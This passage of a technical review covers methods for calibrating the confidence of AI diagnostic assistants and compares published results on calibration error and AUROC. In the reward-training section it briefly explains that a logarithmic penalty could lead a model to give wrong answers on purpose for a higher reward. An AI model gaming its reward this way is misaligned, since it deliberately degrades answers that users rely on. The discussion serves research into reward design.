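The correction assigns 40% to all 30 cases, regardless of kind. Platt scaling has the same limit because it only rescales the ratings. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) applied it to a confidence score from the model Kimi K2.6 on hospital diagnoses. The Brier score improved from 0.219 to 0.124, but AUROC stayed at 0.686.

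The 40% also depends on the mix of failures. If 20 of the next 30 are changes of units and the success rates for each kind stay the same, the assistant will be right about 65% of the time. If all 30 are outcome shifts, it will be right 15% of the time. An engineer could reweight the record to match a new mix. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives the conditions for one form of reweighting. Here, they would require that the success rate for each kind stay the same and that the record cover every kind that now occurs. But the engineer would also need to know the new mix, and the assistant is being used to identify the kind of each failure.

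Corrections have failed this way in practice. *Split the Labor* (2026) tried only one method, fitted to earlier data, and found that it made predictions on later data slightly worse because the base rate of the outcome had changed. For image classifiers, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections helped when images were mildly corrupted but could do more harm than good when corruption was severe.

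### Judging the evidence before the answer

An assistant may find it easier to recognize that it has too little evidence than that its favorite explanation is wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*, built a confidence estimator for cloud incidents on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. A search finds past incidents whose descriptions resemble the new one, about 15 on average, along with their confirmed causes.
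2. GPT-4 reads these and the new incident, but not the proposed cause. It writes several analyses of whether the past incidents provide enough information to judge the new one, then answers yes or no several times. The share of yes answers is the evidence rating.
3. GPT-4 reads the proposed cause and rates it against the past incidents. It considers whether the cause contains false information, whether the past incidents support it, and whether it is detailed enough to act on.
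4. A fitted mapping converts the two average ratings into a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers chose the mapping that minimized calibration error on 2,000 other incidents.

The table shows the calibration error on 3,000 test incidents for causes that GPT-4 had proposed.

| Ratings used | With the fitted mapping | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and cause | 0.082 | 0.118 |
| Cause only | 0.157 | 0.261 |

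Both the evidence rating and the mapping helped. Without enough evidence, GPT-4 tended to rate wrong causes too high and right causes too low. Having GPT-4 write an analysis first also helped, because it otherwise gave nearly every incident a low evidence rating.

However, GPT-4's proposed causes were right in 43.4% of incidents, so giving every cause a confidence of 0.434 would have produced almost no calibration error. Zhang and colleagues don't report AUROC, but they asked people to check the causes with a confidence of at least 80%. The raters judged 86% of these clearly or very similar to the true cause. This is about twice the overall success rate, which suggests that the confidence separates good diagnoses from bad ones. The comparison is rough because the 43.4% comes from GPT-4's grading rather than people's. GPT-4 proposed the causes, rated them and supplied most of the labels, so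 a consistent mistake could go unnoticed.

Later systems also check the evidence separately. *ARGUS* uses a fixed rule to reject a final report until the assistant has gathered a minimum set of evidence for the type of alert. For a program that keeps crashing, the set is the program's state and its logs. The rule checks only that the evidence is there, not that it points to one cause. ARGUS named the right cause in all ten of its test scenarios, so the test can't show whether the rule catches wrong diagnoses.

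Li and colleagues developed SuffiCE, a method that trains a model to judge how much evidence is enough. They made several versions of each medical case by hiding different parts of it, such as the imaging or laboratory tests. They had a fixed copy of the model answer each version several times, then trained the model to predict the copy's success rate before answering. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to "answer now" over "seek more information".

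On real emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases, training raised Kimi K2.6's AUROC from 0.686 to 0.844 and improved its Brier score from 0.219 to 0.105. Unlike Platt scaling, training changed which cases received high confidence.

Li and colleagues also prove that the squared error of a confidence score consists of error in estimating the average success rate for each case and failure to follow changes in the evidence within a case. Suppose the hospital's assistant is right 30% of the time when it sees only column means and 90% of the time when it also sees accuracy by laboratory. A constant confidence of 60% is calibrated over the two situations, but it gives the engineer no reason to fetch the second table. SuffiCE's training penalizes confidence that stays the same when the evidence changes in this way.

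Adapting SuffiCE to data shift looks feasible. An experimenter would plant many faults, show the assistant different subsets of the summary statistics for each, and count how often it found the cause. The assistant's weights would have to be trainable. PACE-LM needs no training, but it needs an archive of past failures with confirmed causes and a way to search for similar tables of statistics. If the archive contains no similar failure, the evidence rating should be low, which would be right for a new kind of fault.

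### Repeating the question

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and use the level of agreement among the answers as the confidence estimate. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) compared this with stated confidence on trivia questions and school mathematics problems, using the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple makes available to app developers.

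| Confidence measure | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Length of the answer | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

The model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, so it carried almost no information. Agreement was clearly better on both tasks.

The researchers then had the model abstain whenever agreement was too low. Of 103 factual questions, it answered only 29 (28.2%) but got 24 of those right, an accuracy of 82.8%, compared with 42.7% when it answered every question. The rule removed 54 of the 59 wrong answers but also 20 of the 44 right ones. If a hospital used this rule, each failure the model abstained on would go back to an engineer, and each diagnosis would cost five times as much to produce.

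Agreement among repeated samples is a useful confidence estimate when wrong answers differ from one another, but it fails when the samples share the same mistake, because repeating a question adds no evidence. Suppose a change of units and a broken sensor would produce the same summary statistics, and the assistant names the sensor 90% of the time because sensor faults are more common in its training data. At least four of five samples will then name the sensor in 92% of cases, whichever cause is real. If the two causes are equally common, diagnoses with high agreement are right only half the time. Agreement therefore measures how consistently the assistant gives an answer, which is useful only if the answers it gives most consistently tend to be correct. For example, nine identical wrong answers undermined the replacement score for Wi-Fi faults.

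On hard questions, a model's samples often agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often but was slightly more accurate. On 50 of the science questions, mini's agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, and its stated confidence had a correlation of 0.21, but the uncertainty intervals were wide and overlapped. The large advantage of agreement over stated confidence in the Apple study may therefore not hold for other models.

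Asking a different assistant only partly protects against wrong answers. In an exploratory check, Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

Reasoning before answering can make a model's errors harder to detect by repeated sampling, because its wrong answers match more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off, leaving everything else the same. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on one mathematics test, the probability of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49. However, reasoning also made errors less common. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%.

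The experimenter must also decide when two explanations of a data shift count as the same. "The laboratory changed its units" and "glucose now uses a different scale" should match. If "the glucose sensor is broken" also counts as a match because it names the same column, agreement will be high even when the samples disagree about what happened. H-LLM already samples several diagnoses, so comparing their agreement with the planted causes would need little extra work. The experimenter could also shuffle the column order between samples, since Ding found that some agreement on multiple-choice questions came from a preference for certain answer positions.

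### Learning from past successes and failures

A model that predicts when an assistant is right can learn from more than the assistant's ratings. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on the questions, the full answers and whether each answer was correct.

The first experiment tested whether a language model can predict its own accuracy better than another model can. Llama3-70B was trained to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly, and Qwen2.5-72B was trained to predict the same thing about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. If Llama had useful private information about its own uncertainty, it should have done better than Qwen.

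The researchers then collected answers from eight language models and trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge whether each answer was correct. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "yes". The table shows how well three versions of Qwen3-8B judged the MMLU answers of Gemma3-27B, one of the eight models.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stating its confidence | 0.160 | 0.738 |
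| Trained on Gemma's record | 0.037 | 0.811 |
| Trained on the records of all eight models | 0.029 | 0.865 |

The two trained versions had the same amount of data per assistant, so the third version learned something from the pooled record that Gemma's record alone did not provide. The third version also worked for Phi-3-mini, a model outside the eight, with an AUROC of 0.876. A hospital that replaced its assistant could therefore probably keep using its old records.

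Confidence levels did not transfer to new questions as well as the ranking of answers did. A version trained on MMLU kept a high AUROC of 0.896 on trivia questions, but its calibration error was 0.105. Correcting its scores with 5% of the trivia data, or about 700 answers, reduced the error to 0.031. If the same is true of diagnosis, a model trained on planted faults might rank real diagnoses usefully, but its percentages would be wrong until they were corrected with real cases.

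Part of the method's success comes from general knowledge, because a model that can answer a question correctly can easily identify a wrong answer. The model trained on all eight records was 7 percentage points more accurate when given both the question and the assistant's chosen answer than when given the question alone. The gain could be smaller under data shift, where general knowledge helps less.

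The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. Xiao and colleagues used about 10,000 training examples per assistant, and the calibrator for clinical tables also depended on thousands of past cases. A hospital with only a few dozen past failures could instead put the most similar ones in the prompt. Xiao and colleagues tried this with five past examples per question. When Qwen3-32B judged Gemma's answers, the examples raised AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796 and lowered calibration error from 0.166 to 0.119, but the smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit. The examples came from a pool of thousands, and a small archive would usually contain less similar ones.

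### Rewarding calibrated confidence

The other methods work around an assistant's poor ratings, but training can also improve the ratings themselves. Ordinary training for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose a diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right.

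| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.07 |

The model gets the highest expected reward by stating the answer's true probability of being correct, p. That reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier one would not always favor the most likely answer. An honest confidence of 40% would have an expected reward of −0.27, while a wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0, so the model could learn to give wrong answers on purpose.

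The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested it on new questions of this kind and on six other datasets.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
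| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The penalty greatly improved calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. But the calibration error on other datasets was still large, at 0.21, so a model can be well calibrated on its training task and overconfident elsewhere.

This experiment is also the best evidence that rewards contribute to overconfidence, because both versions started from the same model. On the other datasets, training only for correctness barely changed accuracy but raised calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46. The version trained with the penalty also had to write an analysis of its uncertainty, but this explains little of its advantage. Its calibration error on the main task was 0.09 without the analysis, and adding the analysis to the correctness-only version lowered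 that version's error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A diagnostic assistant has to give several hypotheses, each with its own confidence. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended the reward to lists of answers in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. The reward is one point for each correct answer on the list, minus the average squared error of the confidence ratings. They trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers on two tasks that resemble diagnosis. In the first, the model lists plausible illnesses from a patient's symptoms, and several answers can be correct. In the second, it answers a version of the two-paragraph questions in which at least one paragraph is always missing and only one answer is correct. The table gives results for the top answer.

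| Training | Calibration error, illnesses | Accuracy, illnesses | Calibration error, questions | Accuracy, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | 0.34 | 50% | 0.48 | 19% |
| One answer, with penalty | 0.02 | 55% | 0.13 | 17% |
| Three answers, correctness only | 0.16 | 42% | 0.38 | 19% |
| Three answers, with penalty | 0.01 | 43% | 0.31 | 19% |

On the medical task, the penalty made confidence in the top answer almost perfectly calibrated, and the list as a whole had a calibration error of only 0.02. The question task is the closer comparison, because a failed diabetes model usually has one main cause and incomplete evidence. The method did much worse there. The correct answer was on the list only 27% of the time, yet the trained model's three ratings still tended to add up to 1, even though the rules allowed a lower total and the reward favored one. The calibration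 error for the list as a whole was 0.44. H-LLM's percentage format builds in the same error, so an assistant trained for data shift should have an explicit option for "none of these causes".

This training would also need far more examples than real failures can provide. The single-answer experiment used 20,000 training questions and the medical one 25,000 cases, so experimenters would have to plant nearly all the examples for data shift. The assistant would then learn how often it is right about planted faults. Real faults can be much harder to identify, as they were for GPT-4 in the study of deep-learning code, so the trained assistant's confidence would still need checking against real failures. To make that confidence useful in ambiguous cases, experimenters would have to plant different causes that produce the same statistics, in roughly the proportions found in practice.
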